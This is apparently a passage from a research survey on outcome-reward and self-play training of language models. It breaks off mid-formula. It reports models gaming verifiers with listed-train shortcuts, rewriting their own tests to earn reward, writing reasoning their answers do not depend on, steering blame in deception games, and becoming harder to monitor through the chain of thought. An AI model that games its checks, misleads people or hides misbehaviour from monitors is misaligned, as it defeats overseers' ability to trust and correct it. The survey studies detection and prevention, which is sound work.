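Conduct that is acceptable in one task can be unacceptable in another, even if the words are the same. Zhang and colleagues trained language models to play the Minion in One Night Werewolf, a player who knows who the wolf is and wins if the wolf escapes. The reward was higher when other players voted for an innocent person of the Minion's choice. With DeepSeek-7B, the share of votes for the chosen target rose by 28.7 percentage points and the wolf side's win rate by 48 points. With Qwen2.5-7B, the rises were 11.8 and 16.5 points. Steering blame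 this way is the Minion's job in the game, but a model that did it to an innocent colleague in a real meeting would be doing serious harm.

How a game is scored can matter as much as its rules. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) trained language models by self-play on one negotiation game with cooperative, semi-competitive and competitive objectives. To see how much the objective can matter, suppose Ann and Ben have to divide a book and a hat. Ann values the book at 6 points and the hat at 4, while Ben values the book at 2 and the hat at 8.

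| Ann's objective | Ann takes the book, Ben the hat | Ann takes the hat, Ben the book |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative: total points | 14 | 6 |
| Semi-competitive: her own points | 6 | 4 |
| Competitive: her points minus Ben's | −2 | 2 |

With the first two objectives, Ann prefers the deal that suits both of them. With the competitive objective, she prefers the deal that leaves both of them worse off, because Ben loses more than she does. The objective also affects whether honesty helps Ben. If he admits how much he wants the hat, a cooperative Ann will give it to him, but a competitive Ann will keep it.

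SPIRAL scores Simple Negotiation as a zero-sum contest, so two players can't both win even if they make a trade that benefits both. A model trained this way practises gaining an advantage over the other player, while most people who ask for help with a negotiation would want a good deal for themselves and often a lasting relationship with the other side.

### Whether conduct carries over

A model might learn to bluff only in games that allow it, or it might learn to mislead people whenever that is to its advantage. In either case, the model makes the same moves and wins the same games during training, so the results don't indicate which it has learned.

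The case for training on games depends on the claim that habits learned there carry over to other tasks. If dividing a problem into cases can transfer from poker to mathematics, withholding information might transfer too. It might not, however, because instructions that name the game give the model a clear cue to behave differently during play, and models already learn from a lot of text in which people bluff at cards and are honest elsewhere.

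There is little direct evidence on whether training in language games makes models less honest. The main tests by Cheng and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Feng and colleagues cover reasoning, knowledge, coding and skill at other games. A model could improve on all of these whether or not it became less honest. Zhang and colleagues warn that the skills they trained could help a model deceive people or exploit their biases. They recommend combining rewards for influence with limits based on truthfulness, consent and users' freedom to decide, but they did not train a model with such limits.

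In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could give the original and trained models the same tasks outside games, such as selling a used car with a known fault, and compare how often each model conceals the fault. To find out whether the game caused any difference, they could train another copy of the original model on a game that has similar conversations but never rewards misleading the other player. Someone would need to read what the models said, since a sale would count as a good result whether or not the model concealed the fault.

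## Audits of the reasoning behind correct answers

Reading what a model wrote is the most direct way to check whether sound reasoning led to a correct answer. Uesato and colleagues had human raters do this, but more recent audits automate part of the work with programs or other language models, so they can cover thousands of answers.

Most of these audits examine models that learned from an outcome reward on problems the researchers supplied, not by self-play. They are still relevant because the solver in a self-play system such as Absolute Zero learns from the same kind of reward. If that reward allows poor reasoning on well-chosen problems with reliable answer keys, it will also allow poor reasoning in self-play. The audits are much weaker evidence of how often this happens there than that it can happen, because a proposer changes the problems the solver practises on and the rate may be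 quite different.

### A rule or a list

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a rule that covers all the eastbound trains and none of the westbound ones. For example, if train 0 is eastbound with a red car and train 1 is westbound with a blue car, a good answer is that a train is eastbound if it has a red car.

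The usual verifier applies the answer to the trains in the puzzle and checks the labels. It accepts the red-car rule, but it also accepts a list of the eastbound trains, which gets every label right without containing a rule.

To tell the two apart, the researchers applied each answer to a second copy of the puzzle, in which the trains and cars had new names but the same colours and other properties. The red-car rule still works there. The list fails because it refers to a train 0 that no longer exists. Let $V(H, T)$ be 1 if answer *H* labels every train in puzzle *T* correctly and 0 otherwise, and let $T^{\Phi}$ be the renamed puzzle. An answer is a shortcut if

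$$V(H, T) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad V(H, T^{\Phi}) = 0$$

The renaming test needs only the final answer, so researchers can use it on commercial models whose reasoning they can't see. It is still an outcome check, though a stricter one, and it catches only answers that depend on names. A rule that listed the full description of each eastbound train would pass the test, even though it might fail on a new train.

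Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 puzzles in four tiers of difficulty and collected one answer per puzzle. The table shows the results for the 250 hardest puzzles and the total number of shortcuts. A genuine rule here means an answer that was still correct after renaming.

| Model | Genuine rules, hardest tier | Shortcuts, hardest tier | Shortcuts, all tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
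| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 84 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Eight models without RLVR | 0% to 14% | 0 | 0 |

The usual verifier would rank some of these models in the wrong order. On the hardest tier, it would accept about 77% of GPT-5 nano's answers (3% genuine rules plus 74% shortcuts) but only about 50% of GPT-5's, nearly all of them genuine.

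GPT-5 mini produced more shortcuts as its reasoning effort increased, from 0 at low effort to 32 and then 84 at high effort (the paper's counts by tier add up to 83). Helff and colleagues suggest that the extra computation may go into exploiting the verifier instead of reasoning better. It seems to do some of both, since by their figures the model also found roughly 250 more genuine rules at high effort than at low, about three times the increase in shortcuts. The test didn't reward the model, so the shortcuts could be a habit from training or a fallback when it couldn't find a rule.

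All the shortcuts came from models that had trained with RLVR, or that Helff and colleagues presume had, but the comparison with the other models is imperfect. OpenAI has not published enough detail about the GPT-5 models to confirm that they trained with RLVR, and GPT-5 nano accounts for almost three quarters of the shortcuts. Two of the three Olmo models, which did train with RLVR, produced none. Three of the eight models without RLVR wrote answers with valid syntax only 47% to 61% of the time, so they had fewer chances to pass any check.

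Some shortcuts were plain lists, while others were phrased as rules but named individual cars. Helff and colleagues find the second kind more worrying and suggest that training may favour concealment. A more innocent explanation is that the models were instructed to give a rule, and a list phrased as a rule comes closer to following that instruction. The renaming test can't distinguish between these explanations.

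### Two runs with different verifiers

A controlled experiment by Helff and colleagues gives better evidence that the reward can cause shortcuts. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on the train puzzles for about 500 steps each. The runs differed only in the verifier, which rewarded answers that were right about the original trains in one run and about the renamed trains in the other.

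The researchers tracked each run's scores on the original puzzles and on the renamed ones, both out of 10. With the usual verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the score on the original puzzles kept rising while the other levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points by the end. With the stricter verifier, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

Moya and colleagues taught their model its shortcut in advance, but the model here seems to have learned its shortcut during training, since the two scores were nearly equal for the first half of the run. The shortcut, listing the eastbound trains, works on every puzzle, whereas the mistakes in Zhang's Python exercises varied and their share didn't grow.

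The stricter verifier removed the shortcut without anyone having to read the model's reasoning. This is encouraging for outcome checks, but Helff and colleagues knew which shortcut to block. They also report only one run with each verifier, and all the evidence comes from one benchmark. They acknowledge that they don't know how far the findings extend to mathematics or other kinds of reasoning.

### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

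Renaming doesn't help with a maths problem whose answer is a number, so auditors have to check the reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports such a check on Qwen3-4B-Base after training with an outcome reward. The researchers gave the model up to 64 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem. The usual measure counts a problem as solved if any attempt reaches the right answer. When they also required sound reasoning, the scores were much lower and seemed to level off as the number of attempts approached 64. The gap would probably be smaller for a single attempt, because over many attempts one lucky answer is enough for a problem to count as solved.

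Checking the reasoning this way is most useful if the model used it to reach its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used two measures to test whether models do this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

The first, causal importance, is based on cutting the reasoning short. The researchers keep only the first *k* tokens of a chain of thought and make the model answer immediately. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model then gives to its original answer, and $p_T$ the probability it gives with all *T* tokens in place. Causal importance is the average difference between the two situations:

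$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probabilities are equal and grows as the difference between them increases. Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 90% after finishing its reasoning. If the probability was already 90% at the first token and stayed there, every term is 0, and the rest of the text made no difference. If the probability stays at 10% until halfway through and then jumps to 90%, each term in the first half is about 0.53 (using logarithms to base 2), so the average is about 0.27.

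A low score doesn't always mean the model ignored its reasoning. If the jump came after a quarter of the text and the model spent the rest checking its work, the score would be only about 0.13. Scores very close to 0 are easier to interpret, because the model must have settled on its answer almost at once.

The second measure, sufficiency, tests whether someone else could follow the reasoning to an answer. The researchers delete the answer from the chain of thought and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. Sufficiency is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Reasoning that says "Multiply 6 by 7" is sufficient, while reasoning that says "Multiply the two side lengths" isn't, although it may be clear to a reader who has the question.

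Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is correct. A model can depend heavily on a mistaken calculation, and another model given that calculation can reach the same wrong answer.

### Results on 40 tasks

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of exercises that a program can grade, and rewarded only the final answer. The causal importance of the reasoning fell on 19 tasks, and its sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks.

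The results varied a lot by task. Causal importance rose on Countdown, where the model combines numbers to reach a target, and on exercises with power functions. It also rose in geometry, where the model learned to write out slopes, line equations and the point where the lines cross. On a matrix task, accuracy improved but the chain of thought shrank to a general plan with no intermediate results. Both measures ended near 0 on eight tasks, including small sudokus, counting bits and Go problems.

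Another model, Llama 3.2 3B, ended up with a chain of thought on Futoshiki, a number puzzle, that consisted of the words "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its instructions. The outcome reward doesn't penalize this, just as SPIRAL's reward didn't penalize poker-playing models whose reasoning text disappeared.

The model may not have needed written reasoning on many of these tasks. To test this, Yu and colleagues trained separate models to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the models that wrote out reasoning were on average about 5 percentage points less accurate than those that answered directly. On tasks where at least one measure was higher, they were 18 points more accurate.

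Auditing the reasoning behind a correct answer matters most when a person reads the chain of thought to decide whether to trust the model, because the text may have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where the reasoning was clear before training, it tended to stay clear, with a rank correlation of 0.62 between sufficiency before and after.

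On the eight tasks with scores near 0, Yu and colleagues also trained the model to imitate 64 examples of clear reasoning from a stronger model before reinforcement learning on outcomes. Causal importance then reached about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without the examples, and sufficiency reached about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1. Uesato and colleagues had likewise found fewer wrong steps when imitation came before training on outcomes.

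Model size may also matter. Models with 1.5 billion parameters ended with low scores on both measures for most tasks. Sufficiency generally improved with 7 billion parameters, but causal importance was still close to 0 on some tasks.

### Mostly sound proofs from an outcome reward

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) obtained a more encouraging result in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (They are not the team that attacked KataGo.) Each of their problems gives a model a set of facts and rules and four candidate conclusions, exactly one of which follows. The properties have made-up names, so knowledge of the world doesn't help. A typical rule might be "If Alice is abcde, then Alice is bcdef".

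The researchers designed the problems to remove easier ways of finding the answer. The program that writes the problems first constructs a proof of each of the four conclusions, then breaks three of the proofs by removing or altering one randomly chosen fact or rule in each. The wrong conclusions therefore have nearly complete proofs, and a model has to find the gap. The program also shuffles the facts and options and assigns new names in every problem. The researchers checked the answer keys of 1,000 problems of each type with a theorem prover and found no errors.

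The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on these problems with a reward of 1 for the right conclusion in the right format and 0 otherwise. For the audit, they used a version trained on their most complex logic, with proofs up to eight steps deep, and collected four attempts at each of 500 new problems. The model gave the correct answer in 1,768 of the 2,000 attempts. A program extracted every plain statement, such as "Alice is abcde", from the reasoning behind those answers, leaving out suppositions. A theorem prover then checked whether each statement followed from the facts in the problem.

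The table compares this model with one trained to imitate correct proofs. The last row gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. The original model averaged 49.4% on these benchmarks.

| | Outcome reward | Imitation of proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 2,000 | 1,768 | 1,941 |
| Statements per correct answer | 50.5 | 6.6 |
| Statements that follow from the facts | 94.6% | 98.2% |
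| Answers explicitly derived in the text | 96.5% | 97.7% |
| Answers that follow from earlier statements | 89.4% | 97.7% |
| Average on other benchmarks | 55.7% | 24.1% |

The model trained with the outcome reward had never received feedback on individual steps, yet nearly all its statements were true and most of its answers followed from them. The 89.4% figure may be too low because, as Wang and colleagues point out, their check can reject valid arguments that skip a step or rule out the other three options.

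The 94.6% figure is a rate per statement. With about 50 statements per answer, an average of 2.7 statements in each answer don't follow from the facts. If these were spread at random, about 94% of the correct answers would contain at least one. They probably cluster in fewer answers, but the audit doesn't report how many. The 94.6% figure therefore can't be compared directly with Uesato and colleagues' 12.4%, which is the share of correct answers with at least one wrong step. The check also doesn't establish that the model had good grounds for each true statement when it wrote it.

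The imitating model shows that sound steps alone don't make a strategy acceptable. Its proofs were shorter and more accurate, but its average on the other benchmarks fell by half. The model with the outcome reward made more mistakes and improved by 6 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to specialization, with the imitating model forgetting general reasoning skills as it learned the logic problems.

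### Why the audits disagree

The three main studies partly disagree because they measure different things. Helff and colleagues tested whether an answer was a general rule, Yu and colleagues tested whether the model depended on its written reasoning, and Wang and colleagues tested whether the written statements were true and supported the answer. The same model could pass one test and fail another. For instance, Wang and colleagues did not cut the reasoning short, so their audit can't rule out that the model sometimes settled on an answer first and wrote a valid proof afterwards.

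The tasks probably matter more. They differ in whether a model can earn the reward without doing the intended reasoning.

| Task | Easier way to earn the reward | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Train puzzles | List the eastbound trains | Shortcuts grew during training |
| Many ReasoningGym tasks | Answer directly | The answer barely depended on the reasoning |
| Hard maths problems | None apparent | Causal importance and sufficiency rose |
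| Logic problems with made-up words | None known | Most statements were true and supported the answer |

The row on hard maths comes from Yu and colleagues, who repeated their training on the most difficult problems in the MATH benchmark. Accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. The training set-up was the same as for the ReasoningGym tasks, so the problems themselves most likely explain the different results. Wang and colleagues' logic problems also seem to require a lot of written reasoning. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, did little better than chance on them at a depth of eight.

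The results suggest that an outcome reward leads to sound reasoning when sound reasoning is the easiest reliable way to earn it. But the studies differ in other ways. Yu and colleagues limited the reasoning to 1,024 tokens, while Wang and colleagues allowed responses of up to 8,192 tokens, and their model came to use about 5,600 on average. Wang and colleagues also started from a newer model, which may have reasoned better to begin with. A fairer comparison would apply all the measures to one model. Researchers could also train Wang and colleagues' model with a verifier that has a known shortcut and see whether its proofs get worse.

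In self-play, the proposer helps determine whether a problem has a shortcut, as with the Absolute Zero programs that leaked information about their answers. Rewarding the proposer for hard problems could improve or worsen the solver's reasoning. Hard problems may make written reasoning necessary, as in the MATH experiment, but about 92% of the shortcuts that Helff and colleagues counted came from the harder half of their puzzles. Harder problems probably improve the reasoning only if no shortcut satisfies the verifier.

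Cutting the chain of thought short could help determine whether the solver in Absolute Zero copied leaked answers. If this made little difference on problems with leaked answers but a large difference on similar problems without them, copying would be the likely explanation.

### Reports from large training runs

Developers of much larger models have reported related problems. Helff and colleagues cite several works, including a 2025 study of reward hacking in production training by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, as evidence that models sometimes tamper with the tests that score them. A model that lists trains instead exploits what the verifier fails to check, without altering the verifier. Helff and colleagues do not say whether any of the cases they cite involved self-play.

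OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include evidence of its own misbehaviour. OpenAI says the findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to avoid detection. However, the system card, as quoted in the essay *Astra is hard to monitor* and in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, also describes a substantial decrease in monitorability in OpenAI's standard evaluations.

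The overview mentions reinforcement learning but not self-play, and it doesn't attribute the decrease to outcome rewards. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), Astra also has a different architecture, built on looped Transformers, which can pass text through the same layers several times before writing the next token. The experts Fortune interviewed worried mainly about other companies extending the technique, not about its effect on Astra.

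A less informative chain of thought makes audits harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues noticed their "uh-oh moment" only because the model had written it down. OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. The drop may well reflect better behaviour, but if the monitor relied partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could be due to a less informative chain of thought. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

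## Tests of stronger checks: formal proof, graded steps and inspection of internals

An audit after training can reveal faulty strategies, but only after the reward has reinforced them. Researchers have therefore tried to build stronger checks into training. Some of these checks test the final result more completely, while others examine how the model reached it.

### Formal proof

A test suite tries a program on a limited number of inputs, while a formal verifier checks a mathematical proof that the program behaves as described on every permitted input. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes PSV, a self-play system built around such a verifier. The model writes programs in Rust, and a tool called Verus checks them.

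Each problem is a specification. Its preconditions state which inputs the program may receive, and its postconditions state what must be true of the output. In one of the paper's examples, the program must find the largest number in a list. The precondition is that the list isn't empty. The postconditions are that no number in the list exceeds the output and that the output appears in the list. The solver writes the program and the extra statements that Verus needs to complete the proof, such as a fact that stays true each time a loop repeats.

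In each round, the solver makes ten attempts at every specification. The researchers then fine-tune the original model on at most one accepted solution per problem. They don't train on rejected attempts, because Verus sometimes rejects a correct program when it can't complete the proof, and an algorithm such as GRPO would discourage that program as if it were wrong.

The proposer then writes new specifications. It receives 12 earlier ones, each labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible according to how often the solver succeeded, and a request for a new one at a given difficulty. Unlike the proposer in Absolute Zero, it earns no reward for writing hard problems.

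The table shows how often a 3-billion-parameter model solved a problem in a single attempt, averaged over five runs. Self-play started from 274 specifications in a separate collection, so it did not train the model on either benchmark.

| Method | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting with worked examples, no training | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Training on accepted solutions to the original problems | 11.0% | 11.0% |
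| PSV | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| PSV without checking solutions | 11.3% | 7.8% |

The paper's abstract reports a larger improvement of up to 9.6 times. That figure comes from a different set-up, in which the model practised on the MBPP specifications themselves and reached 36.8%. The comparison model reached 3.8%, worse than prompting alone. The table's gain of 2.3 times over training on the original problems is a better guide to what self-play added.

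The verifier mattered more than other parts of the system. In the last row, where the researchers trained the solver on all its answers, right or wrong, the new problems barely helped on MBPP and hurt performance on HumanEval. Averaged over nine scores, PSV reached 43.3%. That average fell to 40.9% without the difficulty labels, 38.7% when the proposer always saw the same examples, and 27.9% when solutions weren't checked.

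Raising the number of new problems from 4,000 to 32,000 per round improved the MBPP score from 21.8% to 32.0%, but the HumanEval score stayed at about 14%.

### Is a proof impossible to exploit?

Wilf and colleagues conclude that formal verification gives a "sound, non-exploitable training signal". Their appendix defines soundness more narrowly. A verifier is sound if every program it accepts is acceptable, and for Verus an acceptable program is one that meets the specification. A user needs a further condition:

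$$\text{accepted programs} \subseteq \text{programs that meet the specification} \subseteq \text{programs the user wants}$$

The proof shows that the program meets the specification, but not that the specification captures the intended task. Suppose the specification for finding the largest number in a list left out the requirement that the output appear in the list. Verus would then correctly accept a program that always returned the largest number its data type can hold. If a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, a program can meet it by returning an empty list.

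A specification can also have preconditions that no input satisfies, such as requiring a number to be both above and below zero. Any program meets such a specification, and PSV's filter for new specifications would probably accept it. The filter replaces the program with a placeholder that Verus trusts, which tests whether the specification is well formed, but not whether any input satisfies the preconditions or whether the postconditions rule out useless programs. On average, 47.7% of the distinct specifications that the proposer wrote passed the filter. The paper doesn't report how many of those had either flaw.

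PSV does not reward the proposer for leaving gaps in specifications, so gaps would probably waste training time more than they would misdirect training. The risk would be greater with Absolute Zero's proposer reward. If a specification is almost impossible to meet honestly but has a loophole that the solver finds once in eight attempts, the proposer would receive the highest possible reward.

Gaps in the specifications could also inflate the benchmark scores, because a problem counts as solved when Verus accepts the program. The original MBPP and HumanEval problems come with ordinary tests, which researchers could translate and run on the accepted programs. A program that passed Verus but failed the tests would indicate a gap in the specification or a mistake in the tests.

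Formal proof is still a major improvement over a few tests because it removes one large source of false positives, and a person can read a specification once instead of reading every program written for it. But in self-play a model writes thousands of specifications, so somebody would have to check at least a sample of them.

### Penalising correct answers with flawed reasoning

Few tasks allow a formal proof, so most attempts to strengthen the reward involve grading the model's reasoning. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues used feedback on individual steps to reduce reasoning errors in solutions with correct final answers, although the rate of wrong answers was about the same as with training on final answers. People provided that feedback, and they couldn't keep up with the thousands of new problems in self-play.

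Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, used a language model to find the mistakes instead. To measure the problem, they first had Qwen3-32B check the correct answers of three other models, and it flagged 20% to 40% of them as resting on flawed reasoning. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an ordinary outcome reward, its accuracy rose steadily but the flawed share stayed around 30%.

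FAPO assigns a reward of 1 to a correct answer with sound reasoning, 0 to a correct answer with flawed reasoning, and −1 to a wrong answer. Because GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem, the effect of a 0 changes during training.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem. Early in training, one is sound, two are flawed and five are wrong. The average reward is −0.5, so training encourages the flawed attempts. Later, five are sound, two are flawed and one is wrong. The average is now 0.5, so training discourages the flawed attempts. The switch happens when sound attempts outnumber wrong ones. Ding and colleagues intended this because they found that flawed solutions help a model make progress while it can't yet solve a problem properly.

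The detector is a 4-billion-parameter model trained on labels from Qwen3-32B. A yes-or-no reward would have let it guess which solutions were flawed, so its reward also depended on how closely it located the first mistake. On a test set of solutions that reached correct answers, it found 91.4% of the flawed ones, and 87.5% of the solutions it flagged were flawed.

A 32-billion-parameter model trained with FAPO averaged 54.8% on six benchmarks, compared with 51.0% for the same model trained with an ordinary outcome reward. The table shows the share of its correct answers that still had flawed reasoning. People also checked 20 correct answers per model on each benchmark.

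| Benchmark | Outcome reward | FAPO | Human check: outcome reward | Human check: FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.5% | 7.1% | 4 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| AIME 2025 | 10.9% | 1.7% | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPQA Diamond | 45.7% | 42.0% | 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

The percentages come from Qwen3-32B, whose labels also trained the detector, so some of the decline may reflect mistakes that Qwen3-32B no longer detects. The human checks point in the same direction, but they cover too few answers to settle the question.

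FAPO used only mathematical problems for training and made little difference on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A model can guess the right option on such questions or eliminate the others for bad reasons, so an outcome check would still accept many answers with poor reasoning.

### Checking claims with a program

A program can check some reasoning steps more reliably than a language model can, provided the program can find them in the text. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, first trained models to analyse chess positions in a fixed format. The model lists several candidate moves, states what each captures, predicts how play would continue and estimates the chance of winning. A program extracts these claims and checks them against the rules of chess and the analysis of the chess engine Stockfish.

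Reinforcement learning then rewards both the chosen move and the accuracy of the claims, which the researchers call verifiable process supervision. The method gives more weight to the kinds of claims the model still gets wrong, so a model that already identifies captures reliably gains little from identifying more of them.

The table compares this reward with one that depends only on the chosen move. Both versions started from the same imitation training. The last column shows how often the model chose the candidate it had rated most likely to win.

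| Model | Training | Found the best move | Average error in winning chances (0 to 1) | Choice matched its own analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Imitation only | 21.2% | 0.310 | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reward for the move | 53.4% | 0.452 | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reward for move and claims | 53.6% | 0.218 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Imitation only | 21.5% | 0.346 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reward for the move | 54.1% | 0.732 | 31.2% |
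| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reward for move and claims | 54.5% | 0.286 | 98.5% |

Training that rewarded only the chosen move made both models much better at choosing moves but worse at explaining them. In more than two thirds of positions, the Llama model chose a move that didn't match its own analysis. Qwen began to list the same move more than once instead of comparing alternatives, and the average number of different moves it analysed per position fell from 2.20 after imitation to 1.65. Checking the claims prevented the decline without reducing accuracy.

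Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern on grade-school maths with a much smaller model. The two rewards gave almost the same accuracy, 76.0% and 76.3%. With the outcome reward, 65.8% of the arithmetic statements were correct and 62.1% of final answers matched the conclusion of the reasoning. Checking the steps raised these figures to 90.5% and 88.9%.

This check can still accept poor reasoning, because a true statement may be irrelevant. If a problem asks for the perimeter of a rectangle 20 feet long and 15 feet wide, the statement 20 × 15 = 300 is true but gives the area. Checking the final answer against the answer key would catch this mistake unless a later one happened to cancel it.

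Agreement between the analysis and the choice is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a model could settle on a move first and then write an analysis that favours it. The penalty for inaccurate claims makes this harder, but the estimated winning chances were still off by more than 0.2 on average. Cutting the reasoning short, as Yu and colleagues did, could show whether the choice depends on the analysis.

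The chess experiment also relies on Stockfish, which plays far better than the models. Most tasks have no comparable source of correct intermediate claims.

### When rewarding steps goes wrong

A model can exploit a reward for good steps as easily as a reward for good answers. Ding and colleagues rewarded a model for the proportion of correct steps before its first mistake. The model learned to leave out steps it was not confident about, so its reasoning had more gaps. Its performance improved at first and then stalled.

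In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a small model, with 0.5 billion parameters, on grade-school maths. They rewarded it in one run for the share of its steps that matched a reference solution, and in another for a correct final answer. They also tried mixtures of the two rewards. They measured accuracy on 1,319 problems and, on a sample of 45, checked whether the reasoning was logically well formed.

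| Reward | Correct answers | Well-formed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% |
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 40% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.1% | 60% |

Rewarding only the steps produced the largest number of correct answers but the fewest well-formed solutions. The solutions became long, and some repeated steps or digressed before returning to the right calculation. Each step could match the reference even when the solution as a whole was incoherent. Adding a small reward for the final answer seems to have restored most of the structure.

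The results are tentative because each reward had only one training run and the difference between 22% and 40% is eight of the 45 solutions. According to the paper's abstract, rewarding steps also made the reasoning more valid and brought its length closer to the reference, but the paper's table shows the opposite in both cases. Still, the experiment is a reason not to treat a high score on individual steps as proof of sound reasoning.

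A more basic objection is that orderly reasoning can lead to a wrong conclusion. In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) had a language model audit the reasoning of five others. The auditor, which did not have the right answers, checked whether the steps supported the conclusion, whether the evidence supported the claims and whether the model had considered alternatives. It then sent its criticism to the audited model, which could revise its answer.

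This works well when the reasoning and the answer disagree. In one example, the user suggested the answer was 50. The model added 20 and 25 to get 45, but answered 50 to match the suggestion. The auditor pointed out the contradiction, and the model changed its answer to 45.

The audits were less successful on 1,000 short stories with traps about cause and effect, such as mistaking a correlation for a cause. In 51 cases, no form of criticism helped any of the models. The models' arguments were well organised and named the relevant variables, but they started from the same mistaken idea as their conclusions, so a check for consistency could not detect the error.

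Even with the most detailed criticism, models failed to correct about half of the errors that the auditor detected. The criticism also led them to abandon between 21% and 32% of their correct answers, depending on the model.

The results also depended on the judge. With GPT-4o as judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared to accept good criticism and resist bad criticism. With the stronger GPT-5.2 as judge, Claude appeared to give in too easily, and the share of correct answers it abandoned rose from 17.1% to 33.3%.

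Chang and Geng only tested existing models, but their results matter for training. A reward for reasoning that looks orderly would also reward the arguments in those 51 cases. Stratagem's scores for abstract reasoning have a similar weakness. Making the judge solve the problem before grading, as Zhou did, would help only if the judge didn't share the mistaken idea.

### Training a better grader

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to improve a verifier model along with the model it grades. The graded model writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which often have no final answer to compare with a key. The verifier learns from expert grades to score each proof as 0, 0.5 or 1 and to list its faults.

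A verifier can grade a proof correctly for the wrong reasons, for example by giving a bad proof a low score while describing a fault that doesn't exist. The model being graded has the same problem when it reaches a correct answer through flawed reasoning. The researchers therefore trained another model to check whether the listed faults were real, and used its assessment in the verifier's reward.

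The verifier then provides the reward for a model that writes proofs. That model must also assess its own proof, and it gets a higher reward for an accurate assessment than for claiming that a faulty proof is correct. As its proofs improve, they become harder to grade, which gives the verifier new training material. With a lot of computation at test time, the system reached a gold-medal score on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition.

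These results are strong evidence that a trained grader can support very good mathematical work. The guarantee is weaker than with Verus, because every grade comes from a language model. If the verifier misses a subtle gap in a proof and the model that checks its work also misses it, the proof earns full reward. The process starts from expert grades, but finding mistakes that all the models share would require further expert checks.

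### Comparing results with demonstrations

Another way to reject shortcuts is to compare a model's work with examples of the task done properly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained a second model, called a discriminator, to tell demonstrations from the first model's outputs. The reward multiplies the verifier's verdict by the discriminator's estimate that an output is a demonstration:

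$$R = V(y) \cdot D(y)$$

Here *V* is 1 if the output *y* passes the verifier and 0 otherwise, and *D* lies between 0 and 1. A wrong answer receives no reward, however natural it looks, and a correct answer receives little if it looks unlike the demonstrations.

The researchers tested this on a number puzzle with a deliberately weak verifier. The model returns one file with its solution and another with the tests, which it is supposed to leave unchanged. The verifier runs whatever tests the model returns, so the model can easily pass by rewriting them.

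With ordinary RLVR after imitation training, more than 96% of outputs earned the reward by manipulating the tests. The rate stayed above 96% even when the researchers penalized drift from the imitation model, at every penalty strength they tried. With the discriminator, the rate fell to 1%, and the share of puzzles the model really solved rose from 20% to about 60%.

The discriminator works because a shortcut becomes conspicuous once it is common. An ideal discriminator gives each kind of output the score

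$$D = \frac{d}{d + m}$$

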